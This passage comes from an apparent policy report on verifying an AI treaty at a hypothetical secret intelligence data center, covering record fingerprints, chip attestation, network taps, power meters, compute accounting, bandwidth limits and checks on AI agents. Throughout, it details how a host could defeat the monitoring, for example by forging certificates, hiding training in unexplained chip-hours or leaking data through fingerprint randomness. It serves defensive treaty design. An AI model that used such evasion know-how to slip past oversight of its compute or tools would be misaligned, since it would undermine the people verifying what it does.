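The computer recomputes the 60 fingerprints and compares them with the originals. It then checks each record for signs of training, such as changes to a model's parameters. If every fingerprint matches and no record shows training, the answer is yes. The computer gives the answer at a fixed hour and erases its memory.

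A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 35,000 server-hours, or 7.8% of the month's records, so 60 random picks have a more than 99% chance of including at least one hour of it. In the managed visit, the host could escape detection by spreading the run over 23 days on a tenth of its chips. That wouldn't work here, because the run would still take up the same number of server-hours.

A smaller run of 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling for further training of an existing model, fills only 0.8% of the records. The inspecting state would have less than a 40% chance of finding it with 60 picks and would need about 600 picks to reach 99%.

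Equipment faults would also produce red lights. If one record in a thousand is damaged by accident, an honest host has a 45% chance of failing a check of 600 records. The two sides could agree to overlook up to three bad records, which would cut the honest host's risk of failing to well under 1% a month. But a cheating host could damage the records of its training hours on purpose. With that allowance, the chance of catching the 10^23 run would fall from over 99% to about 77%. The two sides would have to settle this trade-off in advance, as they would when verifying warheads.

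### Chips that nobody can inspect

The shared data center would need modern chips to process the records. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine such a chip fully without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Taking some chips apart would therefore reveal little about the rest. A single altered chip could be enough to compromise the center if it had access to the secret data.

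Scher and Thiergart worry that chip designers, factories, memory makers and others in the supply chain could introduce hidden weaknesses. The governments involved are among the few with the skill to exploit them. Processors with open designs exist, but they are much slower than leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think building hardware both sides trust could take years of joint work, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough.

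The two fears may need different remedies. To prevent leaks, the states could assume the chips are untrustworthy and seal the building around them, with no network connection or radio link. The answer would leave through something as simple as an old processor. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could even signal with a flag visible from far outside. Other leaks are harder to stop. Detailed readings of a chip's power use can reveal data even while the chip is shielding them, so the building would also need a power supply that outsiders could not measure closely.

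To guard against a rigged result, the states could run the same check on two machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips. A back door would presumably favor the country that planted it, so a Chinese machine might wrongly clear a Chinese site but an American one would not. The host would pass only if both machines gave a yes. If they disagreed, the two sides would know that one machine was faulty or rigged, though not which. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for recording network traffic, with a third device from a neutral supplier.

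Tamper-resistant chips may be scarce at first, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using them only to test finished models. That could show that a model had passed agreed tests, but not that a secret site had trained no other model.

### Hidden messages in an answer

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even though each one reveals little. Ten well-chosen questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish about a million. If the inspecting state could choose its own questions, it could learn, for example, which nights the analysts were busy. The treaty should therefore fix the question and the number of answers allowed each year.

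Secret tests are more dangerous. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that shows whether a military's model recognizes a certain camouflage pattern. At the imaginary site, a rival could hide pictures of its newest submarine in a supposed safety test and learn from the result whether the host could identify it. The host could ask for a check on the test, but the checker would also need checking. Harack and colleagues suggest using neutral reviewers, or swapping some of the secret content for public material to see whether the results change sharply, though they don't claim that this solves the problem.

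For the question about training, the simplest protection is to keep nothing in the test secret except which records the inspecting state will pick.

The fingerprints themselves could leak information. If an idle server produced the same record every hour, it would also produce the same fingerprint, and the inspecting state could count the idle hours. The standard remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each record before computing its fingerprint.

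A dishonest recording device could then leak secret text through its choice of random numbers. It could try one after another until the first eight bits of the fingerprint encoded the next letter, which would take about 256 attempts. With 450,000 fingerprints a month, it could leak a novel's worth of text while every fingerprint remained valid. The host can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself.

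### False records

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the record since the equipment made it, but not that the record was true or complete. If the host can feed the equipment false data, or run training on a server that the equipment does not cover, all 600 records will still pass the shared data center's checks and the result will be yes.

This is the AI version of the false template, and it is harder to fix. Inspectors can take a warhead from a missile on duty, but they have no comparable way to pick out work they already know is genuine. They would have to understand how the recording equipment connects to each server and check that the host could not bypass it. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 lacked that kind of knowledge about a building. The host would therefore have to reveal a good deal about its server hall before inspectors could trust a yes or a no.

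### Where the building would stand

The country hosting the shared data center could seize it or interfere with it, so Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral country, or several centers in different countries. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the computers' memory at any time. In 2025 they thought that construction could plausibly begin at once, but that some of the security problems had no publicly known solution. They noted that no civilian AI data center was believed to be safe from a sustained attack by a leading cyber power.

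Neutral hosts may be hard to find. *AI needs trust*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute in September 2026, argues that countries without leading AI companies make better verifiers, because they have no firms to favor and no use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia, which helped rescue the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 by taking the blocked text to the UN General Assembly. But it concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust an American ally equally.

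An intelligence service may refuse to send its records to any foreign country, even on an encrypted disk. The shared computers could instead stand in a guarded room in the host's own country, with inspectors living beside them. Harack and colleagues compare this arrangement to an embassy, which the host state could still take by force. The inspecting state would give up some security, because an opponent with unrestricted physical access can defeat almost any safeguard in the hardware. But it would risk few of its own secrets if the checking program were open.

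For the hypothetical site, a guarded room in the inspected country looks like the more realistic compromise. A neutral country would suit commercial models better, because their owners would be less afraid to send them abroad and the inspecting state would have more secret tests to protect.

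## Hardware checks on whether chips are training a model

The sealed room in the host's country can compare records with their fingerprints, but only equipment in the server hall can make the records. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make them: security features inside the AI chips, devices that copy the traffic between servers, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. At a declared site, the inspecting state has to confirm that the declared work took place and that the chips did nothing else.

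Baker and colleagues had in mind projects lasting much longer than the 2.3 days the hypothetical site needs to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the same methods would have to be much more precise there.

### Statements signed by the chips

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or the work it is running. It depends on a secret key inside the chip and on secure boot, a feature that lets the chip start only with approved system software. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, a job would go as follows:

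1. The operator loads the job, labels it as training or inference, and states where in memory the model and the data will be.
2. The system software checks the label against the code and the movement of data. Chips in a training run regularly combine their changes to the model, for example, which chips doing inference have no need to do.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to that code, model and data.
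4. The inspecting state tests a selection of certificates on a computer that protects the host's secrets.

A host could delete the certificate for a prohibited run. To guard against this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage where the number can only go up. The chips could also slow down unless they received regular confirmation that their certificates had arrived.

Attestation could give the most detailed evidence of any hardware check, because the record comes from the processor that does the work. But a host that extracts a chip's key can sign any record it likes. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. An intelligence service has far more resources than a student, and could also mix altered chips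 into a cluster of unaltered ones, so the chips would have to require certificates from one another.

Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New chips for the hypothetical site would cost only about $150 million, which a large military could afford if anyone sold sufficiently secure ones.

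A readable certificate would show when a job ran and on which model. The inspecting state could receive fingerprints of the certificates instead, but the number of fingerprints would still show how busy the site was. The host could hide this by having every chip, including idle ones, produce a certificate each hour.

### Copying the traffic between servers

A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that someone can check it. The best place for one is next to each chip, where it could record nearly everything the chip exchanged with others. But a chip's connections carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware, which Baker and colleagues think manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but a tap there would miss the work inside each server.

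Even the slower links carry too much data to store in full. One tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to save random samples. Analysts would then have to establish from these samples that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. This analysis would be impossible if the servers encrypted their traffic and the host did not share the key.

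*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes an easier setup in which the host would divide its chips into pods of a few hundred and the taps would cover only the link between each pod and the outside. Inference sends little more than text and files across that link. The taps would fingerprint the traffic without interpreting it. Only the fingerprints would leave the site, and the host would keep the full data.

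The inspecting state could later pick any fingerprint and have the matching request rerun in a sealed room at the host's site. Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rival states to build a complex processor that both trust. The room would therefore hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All of them would run the same check, and a verdict would leave the room only if they agreed.

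The host also has to know that the foreign taps send out nothing except fingerprints. A simple splitter made of fused glass fibers would give the host a copy of everything the taps sent, and the host could recalculate each fingerprint. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light, so the host's own equipment would convert the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes such variations.

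The host could cheat by running a hidden cable between pods, connecting them by radio, or doing the prohibited work entirely inside one pod. Cankaya's design relies on guards, cable inspections, and sensors for radio and sound. It could also test a pod's memory by filling it with random data and requesting pieces of it back at unpredictable times. If the pod returns them correctly and quickly, it has no room left for a secret model. Clearing and filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and the disks would take hours.

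Ordinary taps are a mature technology. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and record its traffic. Operators can add taps to any existing AI data center, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Taps that are secure against both governments are much less mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for one, which combines passive copying with equipment in the data's path. Cankaya's paper lists basic open questions, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

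At an intelligence site, every question analysts asked a model and every answer it gave would pass through foreign hardware. The fingerprints would reveal very little if the design worked, but a mistake in it could expose the site's most valuable secrets.

### Power meters and repeated work

Sensors outside the chips could record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals without relying on the chips or accessing their data. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to use the readings. Inspectors could count the hours in which chips were active and compare them with the minimum the declared work would need. They could estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. They could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the one the declared program should produce.

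A chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the program. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^24 FLOP on paper might take 1.5 × 10^24 in practice. A host could declare more repetition than took place and use the spare operations for something else.

Power patterns are also easy to disguise. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training look like inference if it accepted a slowdown of about 20%. At the imaginary site, this would lengthen the run from 2.3 days to about 2.8. They propose that inspectors read the code of the host's usual approved programs once and record each program's power pattern as it runs. After that, inspectors would need only the meters, and would ask to see the code again if a pattern changed. An intelligence service would have to show its code at least once, and again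 after every major update.

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on current hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, with sensors from Amodo. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also examines how to identify what a chip is doing from physical signals. Laboratory measurements on a chip are a necessary start, but they do not show whether the methods would work in a hall of 5,000 chips whose owner is trying to mislead the inspectors.

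A meter can show that a chip was busy, but inspectors need another method to check claims about what it was doing. They could have a trusted computer repeat a random sample of the declared work. For inference, the computer would give the same input to the same model and compare the answers. For training, it would start from a saved copy of the unfinished model, repeat the steps up to the next saved copy, and check whether its result matched that copy. Repeating 600 of the imaginary site's 450,000 monthly server-hours would take eight trusted servers 75 hours.

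Results can differ slightly even when no one is cheating, because chips add numbers in a varying order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove this randomness with little overhead for inference. For training, inspectors might have to allow a small difference, and a cheat could try to hide violations within it.

A dishonest host could also fake work that passes the test. It might join pieces of different training runs into one record, or write "training" code that just copies a finished model out of the data. Inspectors could counter some of these tricks by choosing a random order for the training data and checking that each saved copy of the model has memorized the data it was just trained on. Random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

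If a site claims to do only inference, the most obvious way to hide training is to exaggerate how much inference it does. The host could declare that it summarized an archive twice when it did so once, or declare questions whose answers a much smaller model could predict. Inspectors would need to look for duplicates and check the model's intermediate calculations as well as its answers.

The power readings would show which nights each server was busy, so they should stay on site. IAEA inspectors already read many of their instruments at the facility, under the owner's supervision. Rerunning the site's computations to check them is more sensitive, because the intercepted messages themselves have to go into the sealed room.

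### Accounting for 3.6 million chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that the declared work adds up to all the computing that the chips could have done. At 50% of peak speed, a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 281,000 chip-hours.

The imaginary site has 5,000 × 24 × 30 = 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use 7.8% of them. To rule it out for that month, the inspecting state has to keep the unexplained share below 7.8%. The accounts might look like this:

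| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis, confirmed by repeating samples | 2,700,000 | 75% |
| Idle, according to the power meters | 540,000 | 15% |
| Switched off for repairs | 72,000 | 2% |
| Classified work other than AI | 180,000 | 5% |
| No explanation | 108,000 | 3% |

The inspecting state cannot confirm the last two rows, which total 288,000 chip-hours, just enough for a prohibited run. The host may be honest, but inspectors cannot establish that from its accounts.

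The margin should be tighter than 7.8%. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50% of a chip's peak speed, but a skilled host might do better. At 90%, the run would need only 156,000 chip-hours, or 4.3% of the month. The inspecting state should assume a speed close to 90%, since it cannot tell how skilled the host's engineers are.

The host could also spread the run over a longer period. If 3% of the site's time went unexplained every month, the host could reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.6 months. To rule out such a run over a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below 0.64%, even at the 50% rate. The inspecting state therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across months instead of restarting the count each month.

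Inspectors can confirm that the analysis took place by repeating a sample of it, but this does not show that it took 2.7 million chip-hours. If the host had found a way to do the same analysis 10.4% faster than the inspectors thought possible, the time saved would be enough for the entire run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate the best achievable speed from theory and from known clusters, but expect significant error to remain. They conclude that sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

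A cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves very little room for accounting error at a site this size, and the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model leaves almost none. A 10^23 FLOP run would use only 0.78% of the site's computing capacity for one month. Accounting seems a realistic way to show that a site has not devoted most of its chips to training, but I doubt it would detect a few days of fine-tuning on a few hundred of them.

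### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could avoid most of this arithmetic by making large training runs impractical. In a large run, many pods of chips each hold a copy of the model and learn from different data. After every step, the pods exchange gradients, which consist of one number per parameter and are used to work out how much to change it. Pods doing inference only need to receive questions and send back answers, so they have no reason to communicate with one another.

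Scher and Thiergart calculated how much more bandwidth training needs than inference for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in pods of 128 chips. During training, each pod has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same pod doing inference needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

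One proposal would limit traffic between pods to one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Loading a large Llama model at that speed would take about 75 days, so a physical switch would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would monitor them between visits, so nobody would need to see the code, the model or the data.

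A limit that the equipment enforces physically suits a secret site unusually well, because the inspecting state needs no traffic reports and so doesn't learn which nights the site is busy.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea of limiting traffic between servers, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, below the chosen limit of one megabyte per second. This limit is eight times the one Scher and Thiergart had suggested, which image generation would have exceeded.

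An intelligence site might need even more, because satellite images and recordings are much larger than text. But pods that train together need heavy traffic in both directions, so negotiators could set a high limit on data entering a pod and a low one on data leaving it.

The test was a proof of concept. The monitoring software ran on the same machines it monitored, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. A hard limit enforced by separate equipment would be much stronger, and they report that Amodo has built a prototype with dedicated network processors.

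### Training methods that need less communication

Developers have commercial reasons to train models across distant data centers, and the methods they invent to do so also weaken bandwidth limits. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each pod trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the pods combine their results. Scher and Thiergart assume such methods could make exchanges 100 times rarer and compression could make each exchange 100 times smaller. Training Llama would then need about 13 megabytes per second instead of 131 gigabytes per second. Their proposed limit would still slow the run about a hundredfold, but a further hundredfold reduction in the bandwidth needed would remove that slowdown.

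Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, combining results every 500 steps. Traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Under a hard limit of one megabyte per second, transferring those 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours.

Reinforcement learning is probably a bigger threat, because the pods would spend most of their time on inference and exchange little data while doing it. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters and so has far fewer gradients to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method. Intelligence agencies would probably use both, since they are common ways to adapt an existing model.

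The limit also doesn't restrict training inside one pod. The hypothetical site would have 39 pods of 128 chips, and one pod could reach 10^23 FLOP in nine days and 10^24 FLOP in 91 days without sending any gradients outside. Smaller pods would slow this training. A 16-chip pod would need 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the same as the unmonitored clusters that the MIRI draft allows everyone. Meta has run Llama 3.1 405B on 16 chips, so analysts could still use a very large model, though less efficiently than with a bigger pod.

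Pods of 16 chips with a strict limit on outgoing data look like the best early check for a secret site. The inspecting state would still have to make sure nobody had added a hidden cable or radio link. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

### Chips designed or made by a rival

Attestation depends heavily on trust in the company that designed the chip. If an American site used Nvidia chips, Chinese inspectors would have to trust signatures from an American product, and the US government could order Nvidia to help forge them. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Huawei chips at a Chinese site. If a Chinese site used Nvidia chips, China would instead fear that a feature that reports on the chip's work was also an American back door.

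A chip's designer normally controls the keys that approve new system software. Baker and colleagues say that states would need a way to revoke and replace those keys. They would also have to check the hardware. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time, scan each under an electron microscope and compare the result with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but several laboratories could work on different layers of identical chips at once.

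Close inspection of a chip may miss a careful alteration. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which added no parts and left the layout unchanged. The change was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

A host that designs its own chips could also understate their speed. If the imaginary site's chips were 10% faster than declared, the host would gain the equivalent of 360,000 hidden chip-hours a month, more than a 10^24 FLOP training run needs. Inspectors could compare sample chips with chips of known speed, but would have to pick the samples themselves.

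Taps and power meters avoid part of this problem because the inspecting state can supply them. Repeating the chips' work does not avoid it so easily, because a trusted American computer may not reproduce a Huawei chip's results exactly, and a Huawei computer might contain a back door that favors the host. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could convert its programs to run on the inspecting state's chips, but that would be a lot of extra work for an intelligence service with hundreds of programs.

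### Weapons simulations and codebreaking

AI chips can also simulate a nuclear explosion or test possible keys to a cipher. A treaty on AI would not limit these uses, but the host could use them as an excuse to keep inspectors away from the chips involved. In the example accounts, classified work other than AI took 5% of the month. If that share never changed and nobody could check it, the host could use it to hide a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two months.

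Baker and colleagues list several ways to deal with such work. The host could:

- move it to ordinary processors or special-purpose chips
- do the same task with a neural network, so that the checks on AI apply
- let a trusted computer repeat part of it, starting from a saved state of the simulation or using a random sample of the items tested
- let inspectors establish from the code, or from the way data moves, that the work is not AI
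- show the work openly, if it is not sensitive

Moving non-AI work, such as classified simulations, off the AI chips is by far the cleanest option for a secret site. The host would have no classified work on those chips to explain, and inspectors would not need to go near the machines that run the simulations, as long as those machines contain no AI chips. The host would have to buy other computers and might wait longer for results. Replacing a weapons simulation with a neural network could save time, but weapons designers may not trust its answers.

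Repeating the work would be very hard to negotiate. A simulation from a nuclear weapons laboratory contains design secrets, and the host would have to put it in a room with foreign computers. Codebreakers would have a similar objection, because their program shows which cipher they are attacking and how far they have got.

Sensors might distinguish a simulation from training. Weapons simulations generally use higher numerical precision than training, and Scher and Thiergart list that among the signs inspectors could measure from outside. But a host could run both kinds of work on one chip. Bandwidth limits don't help either, since a large simulation runs across many servers that constantly exchange results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left such programs out of their tests.

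### Isolated networks and foreign devices

Some checks are easier because classified computers usually stay off the internet. Inspectors have fewer links to tap, and a malicious device has more difficulty sending out what it has copied. But people carry data in and out on disks, so inspectors would have to treat every disk as a link. A host could train a model in separate pods and have a technician carry the updates between them, which might take only a few trips a day with DiLoCo.

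Isolation causes more trouble for attestation, which confirms that a chip is still running approved software. One method is to send the chip questions at random times and require quick answers, but Baker and colleagues warn that this may be incompatible with an isolated network. Chips that need regular permission to keep working cannot get it over the internet, so someone would have to bring it to the site. The daily fingerprints could leave through a fiber that carries signals only outward.

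The host may refuse, with good reason, to allow foreign electronics near secret data, because even a power meter can pick up traces of what a chip is processing. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by having both states agree on one simple, published design. The host could scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and supervise every reading. If the host builds the devices instead, the inspecting state would need the same rights.

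Some checks need less foreign equipment than others. Inspectors can examine the cables and switches that enforce a bandwidth limit without leaving electronics in the hall, provided they return often or rely on seals and cameras between visits. Power meters could sit in the electrical room outside the hall, one for each row of servers. They would be less precise than a meter on every chip but would reveal less to an eavesdropper. If the host rejected even these checks, the remaining options would be to let inspectors live on site or to shut down the chips.

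Published ratings of these methods mostly don't account for refusals to accept them. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

### How many years of work remain

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
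|---|---|---|
| Register of what each chip does | High | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits | High | Under 2 years |
| Power patterns, with temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that can do inference but not training | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

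These are rough estimates by two people, and some of the methods that could be ready sooner depend on ones that would take longer. For example, accounting may take under a year to design, but it needs a way to confirm the declared work, which could take five years.

The readiness of hardware checks had changed little by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 methods by readiness and rated power monitoring as already usable and commercial attestation as nearly ready. The methods a treaty on training would need most still required research: attestation good enough for governments, meters that count operations inside the chip, and proof of how a model was trained.

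The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, lists the split of computing between training and inference among the things states could verify "today or in the near future". That seems too optimistic for a secret site whose owner can forge records and break into security chips, though it may be true of a company that wants to prove its honesty.

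Baker and colleagues were more cautious, and thought a state could probably get around the hardware checks until research had made substantial progress. They also found that most of the specific research problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025, and the main grants they identified totaled $4.1 million in 2024. The 2026 prototypes are real progress, but a test on four chips is a small step toward a system that can withstand attack by a great power.

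Cankaya wants a more ambitious system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, at under 10% of the cost of the AI hardware. Buying and fitting the parts might well be that quick, but finding the system's weaknesses would take longer, and Cankaya published the paper as a draft so that specialists would point them out. In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one participant suggested starting with checks on inference and relying on later audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

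An inference-only rule would suit the imaginary site, whose declared purpose is analysis. The host would give up training there, and inspectors would look for any sign of it rather than measure how much took place. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors more access, such as letting them read the code, until the hardware improves. A commercial data center might accept that for a few years, but an intelligence service probably would not, so secret sites are likely to be the last places where these checks work.

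## Checking whether AI agents are in use

Even if the inspecting state establishes that the imaginary site does no training, the host could run banned agents on all 625 servers, because running an agent is inference. An agent differs from a chatbot only in the software around the model, the tools the software can reach, and how long the agent runs without human input.

A chip's power use can reveal training, but there is no equivalent sign of agents, because an agent's chips do the same work as a chatbot's. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a program that reads only the signal from a chip's power supply. It decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. Power drops briefly and deeply each time training changes the model's parameters, so the program can sometimes spot training that an operator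 has mixed with inference.

Agents also need far less computing than training runs. A training run of 10^24 FLOP fills 7.8% of the site's 450,000 monthly server-hours, and 60 random checks would almost certainly find it. An agent that works on one server for ten hours uses ten server-hours, and the same 60 checks would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the inspecting state would have to check about a quarter of all the records.

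Harack and colleagues judge that rules on using AI are generally harder to verify than rules on developing it, partly because a small amount of use can do serious harm, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of it. Even the content they examine may not show whether a use is harmful, since a model can find the same security hole for a company that wants to fix it and for an intruder who wants to exploit it.

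### A definition that inspectors could check

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The definition is meant for companies that want to find agents their employees run without permission. It covers both commercial coding assistants and scripts of a few dozen lines.

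It also covers a chatbot that makes three database queries before it answers, which most governments would want to keep. A treaty could therefore add a threshold and count a system as an agent if:

- other software acts on the model's output, for example by searching a database, running code or sending something over a network
- the result goes back to the model
- this cycle can happen more than three times before a person decides whether to continue

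The number three is arbitrary, and negotiators might prefer ten. The definition is useful because inspectors can check each condition in the software without judging how clever or independent the system is.

The treaty's wording still leaves several cases unclear. An officer who approves 400 steps in an hour spends nine seconds on each, which satisfies the wording but hardly counts as a decision. A host could divide a job of 60 steps into 20 sessions of three and keep notes in a file between them. A model could also write one long program that does the whole job when somebody runs it, which would count as a single action under the treaty.

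Some systems that act without people fall outside the definition of an agent. Suppose a model labels each incoming message as hostile or harmless, and an ordinary program blocks the sender of every message labeled hostile. This system is not an agent because the model receives no information about the results. Negotiators who wanted to prohibit it would need a separate rule.

### Two systems that share a model

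At the imaginary site, an analyst types a question into a permitted tool. The model writes at most three searches of a database of intercepted messages, reads the results and drafts a summary.

In another room, an operator gives a banned agent the name of a foreign network. For ten hours the agent looks for weak points, logs in to machines and copies files, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The agent and the analysis tool send their requests to the same general-purpose model.

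### A list of approved models

The two states could agree on a list of models that the site may run, each identified by a cryptographic fingerprint. Harack and colleagues expect that verified hardware could show that only listed models had ever been in the chips' memory, and could block any others from running. Attestation is one way to do this.

Inspectors cannot use the list to tell the analysis tool from the network agent, because both use the same approved model. The list would help much more if most of the site ran narrow models, since a model that only translates messages or labels photographs cannot plan a break-in. For example, the host might put narrow models on 600 of its servers and confine the general-purpose model to the other 25, so that inspectors looking for agents could concentrate on those 25. An intelligence service may object that its best translator is a general-purpose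 model.

The fingerprints would disclose little. But if the host adapted its models to new intercepts, each new fingerprint would reveal an update, and a burst of updates might reveal a new target. Updating on the same day every month would hide such bursts.

### Checking that an output came from the declared model

A host could load an approved model and then use a different one to answer requests. Inspectors could check for this by repeating a sample of the work in the sealed room, but the answers often differ even when the host is honest, because chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request on the same model gave 80 different answers.

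Their method removes most of the other variation, which comes from deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, then the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the checker generate these random numbers from the same starting number, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in the experiments more than 98% matched. When they differ, the checker measures how far the host's token fell short of its own choice, then averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

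Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They scored detection from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), counting only thresholds that would wrongly flag an honest host at most 1% of the time. Detection of a model copy compressed to 4-bit numbers scored above 0.999 within about 300 tokens, or some 200 words. Compressing only the model's working memory was a subtler change and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

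The method worked less well on the largest model when the host and the checker used different chips, and the standard score missed a small change in the randomness setting. One honestly run software package gave results so different from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. A checker with American chips at a Chinese site would probably have more trouble than in any of these tests.

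In another test, comparing compressed samples of the model's internal calculations exposed the 4-bit copy within two tokens. But a host could write any text it liked, run the approved model over it afterward and submit the matching calculations, so this method shows only that the approved model has processed the text.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a related approach and measures how far an answer lies from an ideal calculation at full precision. Rounding errors keep answers computed as claimed within a predictable range, while answers from a substituted or heavily compressed model fall outside it. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid repeating the calculation, but Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

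The network agent would pass all of these tests because its output does come from the approved model. The tests are still useful because they make the records believable. If the host replaced the agent's commands with an invented summary, the summary would not match what the model would have written.

The inspecting state would learn only whether the sample passed, unless the sealed room leaked the analysts' questions and the model's answers.

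### Records of tool calls

An agent's tools are easier to recognize than its model. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic published in 2024. The protocol gives requests a fixed format, and a configuration file usually lists the available tools. At the imaginary site, every request from the model to a tool could pass through a small gateway computer. The gateway would allow up to three searches of listed databases per session and refuse everything else.

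Such a rule would exclude much of what agents now do. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that make changes, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

A log of the gateway's traffic would reveal what the host collects, through the names of its databases, and whom it is watching, through its searches. The log should stay on site, like the host's other records, and only its fingerprints should leave. If the gateway simply blocked forbidden requests, the inspecting state would need even less information.

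The host could bypass the gateway by moving the agent's software to an ordinary computer elsewhere on the base. That computer would exchange text with the model, as an analyst's terminal does, and run the commands itself, so no tool requests would pass through the gateway.

Inspectors could look for AI agents on the base's other computers, but Canale and Soulis argue that finding them is difficult even for a machine's owner. They say every agent has a behavioral twin, the same program connected to a service that is not AI. For example, an administrator's script that logs in to 500 machines to install updates looks much like an agent that logs in to as many.

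One study tested detection on a single Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI programs and nine ordinary workloads, and ran everything five times. Two rules based only on behavior flagged every twin, meaning a program that behaves like an agent but isn't one. The study's own detector, which also identified the remote service and the installed software, flagged no twins and caught every agent in most of the runs. But it saw an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three, and it missed some short-lived agents completely.

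The detector is for companies searching their own laptops. An intelligence service could run its own model under any name and write its own software, so it could change the clues the better detector relied on.

### Connections that leave the cluster

Unlike the analysis tool, the network agent needs a connection to the foreign network, so inspectors could check the cables instead of the software. The host would put the servers and the analysts' terminals on a closed network, and intercepted messages would arrive through a fiber that carries signals only inward. Many classified networks are already isolated from the internet, so this may be a smaller concession than it seems.

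Operators could still carry the agent's commands out on disks and bring the replies back. If each exchange took an hour, a 200-step job would last more than eight days, and the operator would be approving every step. Isolation would not help against an agent that worked only inside the host, such as one that spent days searching the host's files.

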